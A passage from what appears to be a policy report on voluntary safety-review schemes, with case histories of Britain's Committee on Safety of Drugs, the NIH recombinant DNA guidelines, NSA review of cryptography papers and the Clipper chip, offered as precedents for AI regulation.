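Fishbein thought that a law might do much of the Council's work. The Food and Drugs Act then covered claims on a drug's package but not in separate advertisements, and he suggested that a bill before Congress might cover those too.

### The compulsory contrast

The United States made review of new drugs compulsory in 1938, three decades before Britain passed its own law. *Phenylbutazone (Bute, PBZ, EPZ)*, a history of one drug in human and veterinary medicine, traces the early push for safety regulation to disasters such as the 1937 poisoning of patients by Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and amendments in 1962 also required evidence that it worked. People usually have this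 system in mind when they propose an "FDA for AI". Under such a law, a high submission rate reveals little about firms' motives. The American law also did little to control trials before 1962. Lord Cohen of Birkenhead, a physician who advised the British government on drug safety, told Parliament that some 1,270 American doctors had received thalidomide and that over 20,000 patients had taken it.

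### Britain's committee without powers

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe malformations in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Its effects became public in November 1961, when British law placed few limits on the sale of new medicines. The government's health advisers set up a sub-committee under Cohen to recommend safeguards. The sub-committee firmly rejected moving laboratory tests of new drugs from manufacturers to a central authority, according to Hansard (1962), the official record of the British Parliament. It proposed instead that independent experts assess the manufacturers' tests.

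Ministers accepted this plan in April 1963, according to Hansard (1963), and said that the industry and the medical profession had promised to cooperate. Two members of the sub-committee, Sir Hugh Linstead and a Mr Grosset, dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not be enough. The government disagreed. It was already reviewing the law on drugs with a view to legislation, but it didn't want action on safety to wait for a large and complicated bill.

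The Committee on Safety of Drugs began work on 1 January 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, a professor of therapeutics at Edinburgh. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry and the Proprietary Association of Great Britain both promised that their members would seek the Committee's advice before starting a clinical trial or marketing a new drug, and would follow that advice. The fullest account of this promise is in *The Costs and Benefits of Regulating New Product Development in the UK*, by the economists Hartley and Maynard (1982).

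The review had three stages, each with its own sub-committee:

1. The manufacturer tested the drug in the laboratory and on animals, and sent in the results. The Committee decided whether the drug was safe enough to try on patients.
2. The manufacturer arranged clinical trials, and the Committee assessed the results before the drug went on general sale.
3. Once the drug was on sale, the Committee collected reports of adverse reactions, which doctors sent in on yellow cards.

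The Committee did no testing of its own. A small staff of doctors, most of whom had worked in industry, handled the submissions. If one of them thought something was missing, he could telephone the company's medical director instead of waiting for the next meeting. The Spectator's *Red taping drugs* (1970), by a former assistant editor of the *British Medical Journal*, put the average time for a final marketing decision at under three months, far less than in other countries with comparable controls.

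### How well firms complied

In March 1964, Lord Taylor, a doctor, reminded the House of Lords that firms had no duty to submit their drugs. He thought they would increasingly do so, "at least, I hope so" (Hansard, 1964). Early signs were good. In a written answer in Hansard, the Minister of Health said his staff had traced only one case of marketing without referral since the scheme began, involving two new formulations of a standard drug. He knew of no clinical trials run without referral.

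The Committee had rejected ten drugs by February 1965. Kenneth Robinson, by then the minister, said the Committee had no evidence that any of them had gone on sale (Hansard, 1965). That July he gave the fullest list of breaches, naming five drugs from five manufacturers that had apparently reached the market without clearance (Hansard, 1965). He attributed all five to misunderstandings. The Committee later cleared three of them, and the other two were no longer on the market.

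Lord Taylor had guessed that about 500 new preparations came forward each year. If he was right, nearly 800 came forward in the scheme's first 19 months, and the five breaches were about 0.6% of them. That rate is rough but probably close for drugs on sale, because a firm can't sell a prescription drug without telling doctors about it, and so can hardly hide it from reviewers. A firm could more easily have hidden a small trial in one hospital or left an awkward result out of a submission. The Committee relied on firms' own data, and a count of unsubmitted drugs can't show whether those data were complete.

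Submissions continued at a steady pace in later years (Hansard, 1972). The statutory Committee on Safety of Medicines replaced Dunlop's committee in September 1971.

| Period | Reviewing body | New submissions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | Committee on Safety of Drugs | 791 | 66 |
| 1969 | Committee on Safety of Drugs | 848 | 71 |
| 1970 | Committee on Safety of Drugs | 714 | 60 |
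| January to August 1971 | Committee on Safety of Drugs | 554 | 69 |
| September to December 1971 | Committee on Safety of Medicines | 147 | 37 |
| 1 January to 13 March 1972 | Committee on Safety of Medicines | 86 | 36 |

These figures count submissions for both trials and marketing, so one drug could appear twice. The number fell in late 1971 even though firms now had a legal duty to apply. One likely reason is that the new law let officials approve clear cases themselves and send only doubtful ones to the expert committee. The monthly rate just before the change was no higher than in 1969, which suggests that firms had not hurried to submit before the new rules took effect.

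In the five years to March 1972, the two committees recommended new warnings, restrictions on sale and changes to approved uses for drugs already on the market. The companies accepted every recommendation. Companies also withdrew some products after informal talks with the committee's staff, though nobody kept a precise count.

### Why British firms complied

Robinson himself attributed compliance to the threat of publicity. The Committee kept submissions and refusals confidential, but it could announce that a firm had marketed a drug without or against its advice, which Robinson called "a very powerful sanction". A firm could therefore submit a doubtful drug and be refused without public embarrassment, as long as it then kept the drug off the market. Submission had been riskier for firms under the AMA's Council, which routinely published its refusals. Robinson did not use the sanction even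 against the five firms he knew about, saying that it would be "invidious" to name them.

Thalidomide explains why the scheme began when it did. The Spectator's *Living with Drugs* describes a public outcry that the government could not ignore. No manufacturer wanted to be responsible for the next such disaster, and even firms that had never sold thalidomide had reason to fear for their industry's reputation. But the memory of a disaster nine years earlier seems a weak explanation for the 714 submissions in 1970. No one could promise that the scheme would have stopped thalidomide, either. Cohen told the Lords that the drug's effects could not have been avoided, although he thought the new reports of adverse reactions would reveal a similar problem sooner.

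*Red taping drugs* gives more weight to the threat of a law, saying that manufacturers could plainly see that defying the Committee would force the government to legislate. But the government intended to legislate anyway, and had said so in April 1963. In Hansard (1966), Robinson said that a bill would come when Parliament had time, and noted in the same answer that the industry was cooperating fully. Firms also made more submissions in 1969 than in 1968, even though the Medicines Act had passed in October 1968 and compliance could no longer prevent a law.

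The expected law may have influenced firms in other ways. They would soon need licences, probably from people they already dealt with, so they had good reason to stay on friendly terms. They could also hope to influence the law, and those that wanted a lenient one had reason not to give ministers examples of bad behaviour. Robinson told Parliament that the bill would have been worse without the Committee's four years of experience, and he promised to keep the flexible methods that had developed under the Committee.

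There is little evidence that the National Health Service acted as a gatekeeper for new drugs, although it was the main customer for prescription drugs in Britain and could have done so. *Phenylbutazone* describes officials in the 1950s who worried about the service's growing drugs bill but avoided cost controls for fear of harming a successful export industry. The service had more influence through its doctors. Before 1964, a committee under Cohen graded new drugs for them, and Lord Taylor said that a poor grade could mean a "death blow" to a product in the long run, even if it sold well at first. The Ministry of Health also sent every doctor in the service a journal about new drugs. A public warning from Dunlop's Committee would have reached nearly everyone who could prescribe the product, which helps to explain why Robinson thought the threat so strong.

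The industry's organisation also made cooperation easier. Two associations could speak for their members, and the Committee's staff could telephone the people responsible for a drug. But around 1980 Britain had 83 major drug manufacturers (only 15 of them British-owned), more than the fifty firms in the earlier invented example, where free-riding kept every firm from taking part. The associations' promise on behalf of all their members may have helped to overcome this problem, but it could not bind firms that were not members.

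The thalidomide scandal was recent when the scheme began, and the other three conditions lasted throughout its life, so it is impossible to tell from the British record which of them were necessary. Comparing the scheme with the AMA's Council doesn't settle this either. The Council met much more open resistance, and for most of the period that Puckner and Fishbein describe it had no promised statute behind it. But it also required firms to give up profitable claims for as long as they sold a product, whereas Dunlop's Committee mainly asked for safety data and a wait of a few months. British firms may have complied because they were under more pressure or because less was asked of them.

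### Why a law replaced it

The scheme's founders had always meant it to be temporary. Hansard (1968) records a minister reminding the Lords that Cohen's report had proposed a voluntary system first and a statutory one later. In its report for 1965, Dunlop's Committee said that, because manufacturers cooperated, the lack of legal powers had not hampered it, but that the arrangements should have a permanent basis in law. The people who ran the scheme wanted legislation despite good compliance because they could not be sure that compliance would last.

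Voluntary review also left out much of what the law later covered. Hartley and Maynard report critics' complaints that firms had no legal duty to submit drugs for review and that nobody licensed or regularly inspected drug factories. Hansard's *Medicines Bill* shows that the bill Robinson presented in early 1968 covered manufacturing, wholesaling, labels, advertisements and retail sale as well as the approval of new drugs. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, adds that the Act required officials to consider a drug's effectiveness as well as its safety. A voluntary committee might have taken on some of these tasks, but inspecting factories would have required many more staff and the consent of every owner.

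Politics played a part too. *Red taping drugs* claims that Robinson had attacked the voluntary plan while in opposition and felt bound to replace it once in office, even though it had turned out well. The article praises the Committee for avoiding any serious mistake at a fraction of the FDA's cost. In Parliament, the Conservative MP Maurice Macmillan supported the bill's aims but complained that it gave ministers wide discretion, allowed inspectors to enter business premises without notice, and reversed some procedures that worked well.

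The new system kept much of the old one. Dunlop became the first chairman of the Medicines Commission, which advised ministers on the Act, and licensing did not begin until September 1971, almost three years after the Act passed. Dunlop's Committee had concentrated on new drugs, and the new system kept this weakness by automatically licensing about 36,000 products already on sale. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, a study of hormone pregnancy tests, notes that the health department did not set up a committee to review the old products until 1975 and did not finish the review until 1990.

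By 1980 manufacturers were complaining about the cost and delay of licensing, and Hartley and Maynard even discussed a return to voluntary review. Their publisher, the Office of Health Economics, had been founded by the industry's trade association. The government kept the law but exempted suitable drugs from the certificate that firms needed before a clinical trial, which removed much of the delay at that stage.

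## Case histories from biology: recombinant DNA rules and industry

Scientists make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different organisms. They usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it every time it divides and may also make a useful protein from it, such as human insulin.

The first request for restraint in recombinant DNA research came from the scientists doing the research, whereas in medicines, doctors and officials asked drug makers to accept review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), a major US federal funder of medical research, then wrote rules for the institutions it funded. Companies that took no federal money could legally ignore those rules, but many chose to follow them.

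### From the moratorium to the NIH Guidelines

Scientists worried that they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into one that spread disease. In 1973 researchers at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the Academy appointed a committee under Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford. Berg had already dropped an experiment of his own after a colleague objected to its risks.

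In July 1974 Paul Berg's committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily put off certain experiments. The letter also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international conference. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a federal bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan also said he knew of no violations. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed. The request was also easy to honour, because it covered only some experiments and scientists could expect the conference to reconsider it within months.

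About 150 people attended the conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They recommended that most experiments go ahead with precautions matched to the risk. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed cabinets and controlled air flow. Others were biological, mainly the use of weakened microbes that were unlikely to survive outside a laboratory.

NIH turned these recommendations into its Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research, issued in the summer of 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of physical containment. Each institution needed a biosafety committee to oversee its work. The national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised NIH on the rules and on the riskier proposals. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the research they funded.

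### How companies came into the scheme

The 1976 Guidelines did not cover private companies. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reported that most industries had decided to comply anyway. They had no formal way to do so until January 1980, when NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to the Guidelines.

*Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, by the NIH official Talbot, gives the best account of the guidelines' provisions for companies. A company could register its experiments with NIH, ask what a rule meant, or have NIH certify a new combination of microbe and DNA carrier. It could also send NIH a list of its biosafety committee's members, and NIH would check that the committee met the rules.

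Most review under this system took place inside the company, where the firm's own committee examined its experiments. NIH reviewed the committee, which the Guidelines required to have at least two members from outside the institution, but these members often had backgrounds in genetic engineering. Registration therefore provided weaker outside review than submitting a drug to Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs.

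Large-scale production came closer to pre-release review. Under the 1978 version of the Guidelines, certain experiments with more than 10 litres of material needed approval from the NIH Director. Companies voluntarily submitted proposals to exceed that limit, including plans to produce human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. RAC studied them and recommended approval, and NIH agreed. Talbot mentions no refusals, so these cases can't show whether a company would have obeyed one.

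Companies had commercial reasons to submit these plans. They needed FDA approval to sell new medicines, and in December 1978 the FDA announced that it intended to propose its own rules on recombinant DNA. A firm that hoped to sell insulin had little to gain from disputing its production methods with another federal health agency.

The main obstacle on record was secrecy. Around 1977 Norman J. Latker, a government patent lawyer, warned in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* that a bill before Congress made no special provision for information that researchers would have to give the government, so the laws on open records and open advisory meetings would apply to it. He was writing to institutions, but a company with a new production process had at least as much reason to worry. The voluntary section of 1980 addressed this concern by setting out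 how NIH would protect proprietary information.

### How many companies took part

By 1983, 51 companies had registered biosafety committees. Four years later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed all 312 committees on NIH's register. GAO's *Biotechnology* (1987) counted 64 company committees and estimated that these companies were about half of the firms doing recombinant DNA research. That implies roughly 130 eligible firms, although GAO had to combine three sources to make its estimate.

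Participation was therefore about 50%. Coverage is unknown because nobody measured how much of the industry's research the registered firms did. If the largest firms registered and small ones didn't, the scheme would have covered well over half of the research.

GAO also compared the companies with universities and other public bodies, most of which had to follow the Guidelines. The companies, whose compliance was voluntary, did better on most of the measures where the two groups clearly differed.

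| Practice | Public committees | Company committees |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted an emergency plan | 41% | 73% |
| Had a health surveillance programme | 30% | 66% |
| Adopted stricter rules than NIH required | 20% | 50% |
| Raised containment above the required level | 19% | 36% |
| Encouraged open meetings | 9% | 0% |

These figures don't show that volunteering makes a laboratory safer. The gap could be a selection effect, because careless companies could stay off the register while careless universities with NIH grants could not. The answers also came from the committees' own chairs, who had a reason to describe their work favourably, though GAO promised them confidentiality.

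GAO asked the committee chairs how likely it was that someone at their institution was doing research that needed review but that the committee didn't know about. In the companies that had joined, 26% of chairs said this was at least somewhat likely, compared with 35% in public bodies.

### Failed bills and local ordinances

When the Guidelines appeared in 1976, a law for industry looked likely. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to see that everyone followed them, and in 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended extending them to companies by law. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, with proposals ranging from laboratory licences to a total moratorium. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

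Cook-Deegan gives several reasons why the bills lost momentum. RAC had started work and was admitting members who weren't scientists. Researchers increasingly agreed that accidents were unlikely to cause serious harm, while their first successes with useful genes drew attention to the benefits. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills.

NIH opened its voluntary procedure in January 1980, more than a year after the main bills had died. That month, Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduced a bill that would have made companies notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it. The number of registered companies still rose from 51 in 1983 to 64 in 1987. The rise doesn't prove that more firms were willing to join, since the number of biotechnology firms may also have grown, and Congress could always have returned to the subject after an accident. But it fits poorly with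 the idea that firms comply only while a bill is advancing.

Some local governments passed binding rules. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a six-month moratorium on recombinant DNA research at the two highest containment levels at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The council appointed a review board whose members included a nurse, an engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom had expertise in recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

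Princeton, Berkeley and several other towns also made the Guidelines mandatory, and New York State and Maryland passed similar laws. GAO noted that local governments or federal agencies required some companies to comply, so an unknown number of the 64 firms on the register were not really volunteers. Local laws also gave national companies a practical reason to follow one set of rules everywhere, since a firm that ignored the Guidelines in one town might need to adopt them to open a laboratory in another.

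### The uncertified plasmid at UCSF

The first known breach occurred at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where researchers were racing other groups, including one at Harvard, to copy the insulin gene. They wanted to use a new plasmid, a small loop of DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium. RAC provisionally approved it in January 1977, but the Guidelines also required the NIH Director to certify it, and he had not yet done so.

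After the laboratory heard of the approval by telephone, two researchers, Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg, went ahead with separate experiments on rat genes. Ullrich had been in the United States for only six months and apparently did not know that approval and certification were different. On 1 March an NIH official confirmed to the laboratory's co-director that the plasmid was not certified. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. NIH certified an older plasmid in April, and he repeated the work with it. UCSF announced the result at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach.

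The public learned of it on 30 September, when the journal *Science* published a report. In October, The Harvard Crimson (1977), a student newspaper, reported that scientists were questioning how UCSF had worked so much faster than the Harvard group under the same rules. Senate hearings followed in November. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action.

NIH certified the forbidden plasmid in July 1977, and it turned out to be safer than the one Ullrich used for his second attempt, so the breach posed little physical danger. But it mattered politically, because at least some people at UCSF and NIH knew about it in March, while Congress was deciding how far to trust scientists to police themselves. Cook-Deegan thinks that prompt disclosure might have led to a stricter law, but that it might also have reassured Congress if UCSF had shown that it could find and correct its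 own mistakes.

The episode later hurt the University of California in a patent dispute with the drug company Eli Lilly. In the 1990s, a federal judge questioned the university's earlier account of what its researchers had done and ruled against the university, which appealed. A company that holds valuable patents could face the same problem if it concealed a breach.

At about the same time, NIH suspended the recombinant DNA grants of Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who openly called the technology's dangers "imaginary", for five months while it investigated why he had no formal safety agreement on file. The paperwork had gone astray, and investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules. The suspension was a heavier penalty than anyone at UCSF received for an actual violation.

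### Martin Cline's patients

The second confirmed breach was deliberate. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by adding genes to patients' cells. In May 1979 he asked a UCLA committee for permission to try this on people. The committee consulted four outside experts, who all thought a human trial was premature.

In July 1980, Cline treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy without waiting for UCLA's committee to decide on his proposal. He had told the hospital in Israel and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. The committee rejected the proposal the day after he finished the second treatment. That September, NIH asked the university whether the rumours about his work were true, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story.

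NIH concluded in May 1981 that Cline had violated both the recombinant DNA Guidelines and the rules on human experiments. He had already resigned as head of his department. Cook-Deegan says NIH ended several of his grants, but according to the federal health department's grant appeals board, which ruled on Cline's appeal (GAB 1982), NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one grant and attached conditions to the others. Cline also needed NIH's approval before starting any new research on people or with recombinant DNA.

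### What the loss of a grant could and could not reach

The Cline case shows that a funder's power can extend beyond the experiments it pays for. Cline had paid for the treatments abroad with non-federal money from UCLA, although NIH had supported earlier stages of the work. The Guidelines still applied, because they covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH support for such work. The grant NIH cut was for research on mice and had not begun when he treated the patients.

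But the penalty came after he had treated them, and it depended on rumours and a newspaper report. Grant conditions could not stop a determined researcher in advance, especially one working abroad.

The NIH rules also could not be enforced against anyone who didn't need a grant. If a company with no federal funding had used an uncertified plasmid to reach a valuable gene first, as UCSF did, it would have had no grant to lose. NIH could have refused to deal with it under the voluntary scheme, and the publicity might have hurt. The joining condition would then depend on other factors, such as the company's relations with the FDA and with the town where it worked.

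Mandatory rules could also have weak penalties. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a researcher at Montana State University, injected genetically altered bacteria into 14 elm trees to see whether they would fight Dutch elm disease. The EPA had told him he needed its approval first. His university reprimanded him, and the EPA required him to have a co-sponsor and prior committee review for future applications. An EPA official admitted to GAO that these sanctions were mild but said the agency could do nothing else.

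Strobel's university was also supposed to have a biosafety committee because it received federal funding, but it did not set one up until December 1986, after years of recombinant DNA research. The committee's chairman had written to every department asking about such work, and Strobel had not replied. After the event, the committee decided that the NIH Guidelines probably did not apply to his bacteria, although the EPA's rules did.

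### When relaxing the rules counts as a lapse

NIH began loosening the Guidelines within three years of issuing them. In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The December 1978 revision lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the least risky. In January 1980 NIH relaxed the rules for many experiments with the standard strain, which scientists used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain. By 1987 less than a fifth of the research covered by the original rules still needed a committee's approval.

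NIH was still applying the rules to the experiments it considered risky, so the scheme had not lapsed, even though on paper it looks like one in decline. NIH also changed the rules openly. Anyone could propose a revision, NIH published it at least 30 days before RAC met, and RAC debated it in public. From 1979 NIH ran a programme to assess the risks, which supplied some of the evidence for further changes.

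Much of the judgement that the experiments were safe came from scientists who wanted to do them, which is a fair reason for suspicion. NIH partly addressed this concern in 1978 by enlarging RAC to 25 voting members and requiring at least six to have expertise in fields such as law, ethics or public health. The later record also supports the scientists' judgement. After a decade of work in thousands of laboratories, Talbot reported that no one had demonstrated an actual hazard.

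In April 1981, two researchers in the field, David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties, even for grant holders. A working group rejected this, and in February 1982 RAC voted 17 to 3 to simplify the rules but keep them mandatory for NIH-funded institutions.

Because the Guidelines had been relaxed, a firm that registered in 1987 accepted a much smaller burden than one that followed them in 1977, which may partly explain the growth in registrations. In 1984, the staff of a House subcommittee urged RAC to stop reviewing projects without NIH funding, including those from companies, and wanted the EPA to take a larger role. But the Federal Register (1994) shows that NIH's Guidelines still had a section on voluntary compliance ten years later.

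### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

Most review of recombinant DNA research took place before the experiments began. But in 2011 the US government had to deal with two experiments that were already finished. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. The teams submitted their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

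That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce the request. The journals delayed publication, and the authors reluctantly agreed to prepare shortened versions on the understanding that scientists with a good reason could see the rest. In January 2012, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment and later extended it to about a year.

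Officials never found a workable way to give the full papers only to those who needed them. In March 2012 the board examined revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months. The authors and journals had complied with a request to wait, but because the board reversed its advice, nobody learned whether they would have accepted permanent cuts. Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government to send his paper to *Science*, and he applied for it under protest. Unlike the American board, the Dutch authorities had the legal power to stop him.

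US policy has since moved the review of such research to an earlier stage, again mainly through conditions on federal money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the previous administration's 2024 policy. Under his order, violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. He also told officials to draft a strategy for research without federal funding, and to propose legislation where the government lacked the authority to control it.

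## Case histories from cryptography: paper review, key escrow and export deals

The American board that asked flu researchers to shorten their papers had no legal power behind it. Officials worried about cryptography, the science of codes and ciphers, had more leverage because US law treated encryption as a weapon and required companies to get a licence to export it. Between 1981 and 1996, researchers and firms received three requests that they could legally refuse: to send papers to an intelligence agency before publication, to build telephones that the police could listen to, and to develop software whose keys the government could obtain.

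### Why the law treated encryption as a weapon

The National Security Agency (NSA) deciphers foreign governments' messages and protects the US government's own. Few people outside governments made much use of ciphers until the 1970s, when banks and other businesses began to want them. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, lists the government's fears about open research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not easily break, or learn that their existing ones were weak and replace them. Published work might also help them read American messages. That danger would last for decades, because the NSA was working on equipment that would stay in use through 2030.

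The Munitions List, the government's register of weapons and military equipment, included encryption devices and technical data about them. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) states that anyone who deliberately exported either without a State Department licence risked a fine of up to $100,000 and two years in prison. "Technical data" included unclassified information that someone could use to design or make a listed device. Publishing an academic paper on ciphers could arguably count as exporting such data, since foreigners might read it.

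In 1978 a Justice Department memorandum concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own ideas. The memorandum was not binding, but it made a prosecution over a paper look risky. The government had a stronger legal position on products. Companies could make and sell any encryption they liked inside the United States, but they needed a licence to sell it abroad (Blaze, 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*).

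### Sending papers to the NSA

In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, giving only his home address. He warned that cryptography papers at a planned symposium might expose the institute and the authors to prosecution under export law. The institute went ahead, but faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them. Admiral B. R. Inman, the NSA's director, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) also describes the warning as unofficial.

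The government also officially tried to keep an encryption device secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on it. The Patent Office ordered him not to disclose how it worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reasons and didn't say how long the order would last. After public protests, the government withdrew the order in June 1978.

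Inman then asked for a discussion with academics. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered compulsory review of papers and rejected it, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed. They also thought that researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Their proposal of 1981 had these steps:

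1. The NSA consults the technical societies and announces which subjects it wants to see papers on.
2. An author sends a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returns it promptly, with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and explains them as far as it can.
4. An author who disagrees can appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
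5. The author and the journal decide what to publish. Neither has to accept the NSA's advice, or the committee's.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as support for controls.

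Wallerstein reports that about 46 papers had gone through the procedure by 1982. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Cryptographers published fewer than 100 papers a year at the time, so the procedure covered at least 46% of the field's output if the 46 papers arrived over one year, or at least 31% if they arrived over 18 months.

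Pierce, by contrast, judged the scheme a failure, quoting a description of it as "all but officially ignored" by the researchers it was meant for. But that description comes from a book published in 1982, and the NSA did not send mathematicians its procedures until April of that year, so the book can cover only the scheme's earliest days. Wallerstein's count is better evidence, although a few institutions may account for much of it. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, already routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography research.

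Authors had little reason to refuse review. The NSA read a paper at the same time as the journal's referees, so the delay in the joining condition was close to zero. The expected loss was also close to zero, because a bad finding had no automatic consequence. The NSA disliked this arrangement because it feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one that reported a radical breakthrough, might be published before the agency's reviewers had finished reading it.

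Some authors were also less free to refuse review than the scheme implied. The National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the academic research, had let the NSA look at grant proposals since 1977. In December 1980 it gave the cryptographer Leonard Adleman a grant on condition that he report any results that might need classification and hold them back for up to 60 days of review. MIT objected to similar wording in a colleague's grant and negotiated a change. Pierce adds that the NSA threatened to enforce stricter laws if researchers did not cooperate. The 46 papers therefore can't be used to estimate how many authors would have submitted their work without pressure from funders or the threat of stricter laws.

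### Ralph Merkle's paper

The best-known dispute under the scheme involved Xerox. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist there, had designed ciphers that ran quickly in ordinary software, when most encryption systems needed expensive equipment. Xerox gave his paper to government officials while seeking a licence to export a program. According to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989), Xerox executives said the NSA had asked them not to publish the paper, but an NSA spokeswoman said the agency had no record of reviewing it.

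Xerox held the paper back, for reasons that are also in dispute. Gilmore, a computer consultant, claimed in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989) that the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. Xerox's head of research called it a business decision unrelated to NSA pressure. If Gilmore was right, being a customer gave the NSA influence over Xerox that it did not have over a professor.

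Gilmore had received a copy from one of the paper's reviewers. On 13 July 1989 he posted it on Usenet, a network for sharing messages between computers, and it reached more than 8,000 sites. Merkle said he disagreed with Gilmore's decision, but neither he nor Xerox could reverse it. Gilmore argued that the export rules exempted anything already on sale to the public, and he offered printed copies for $10 to make sure the paper qualified. He faced no criminal charges, and Xerox did not sue him.

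By 1982, 44 of 46 papers (96%) had raised no concern, and in 1989 the NSA said it approved about 93% of the papers it received. Neither figure includes papers that authors never sent. Markoff reported that many universities and corporate laboratories cooperated, but some mathematicians refused because they saw the scheme as a threat to the free exchange of ideas.

Cryptographers now publish without asking the NSA, so the scheme has lapsed, though it is hard to say when. It had suited a field of a few dozen people, most of whom worked together. As the field grew, more authors had no ties to the NSA or to anyone who had agreed to the scheme. Merkle's case also showed that anyone with a copy could release a paper its author had agreed to delay.

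### The Clipper chip

The NSA's next voluntary scheme, Clipper, was a product standard rather than a review, but it began when officials asked AT&T to change a product, as reviewers might.

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on any ordinary telephone using the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a widely used cipher with a 56-bit key. Officials worried that criminals would buy the device to avoid wiretaps, so the NSA designed a chip called Clipper that encrypted calls more strongly but let the police decrypt them. In *Clipper Encryption* (1993), FBI director Sessions described a plan to buy 9,000 devices modified to use Clipper for about $9 million, probably with money seized from criminals. At about $1,000 each, they cost roughly half as much as the secure telephones the government was already using. AT&T agreed to use Clipper and recalled the original model.

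The White House announced Clipper in April 1993 as "a voluntary program", according to ACM (1994), a report from the computer scientists' professional association. Key escrow, the system behind it, worked like this:

1. The factory gives each chip a serial number and its own secret key, called the unit key.
2. Officials split the unit key into two parts and give them to separate agencies. The government chose NIST and the Treasury. Neither part is enough to decrypt anything.
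3. When two people start a secure call, their devices agree on a session key, which they use only for that call.
4. Each device also transmits its serial number and a copy of the session key that only its unit key can unlock.
5. Police with a court order or similar authority record the call, read the serial number and ask the two agencies for their parts of the unit key.
6. They put the parts together, unlock the session key and decrypt the conversation.

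The government offered customers stronger encryption in return. Clipper's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than the DES key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so an attacker would have to search about 16.8 million times as many. Manufacturers could also export Clipper products freely, which they could not do with other strong encryption.

Very few customers accepted the offer. Blaze says AT&T was the only company ever to make a full product based on the system. The government was the product's only major customer, and most of the devices it bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. AT&T eventually sold the division that made them.

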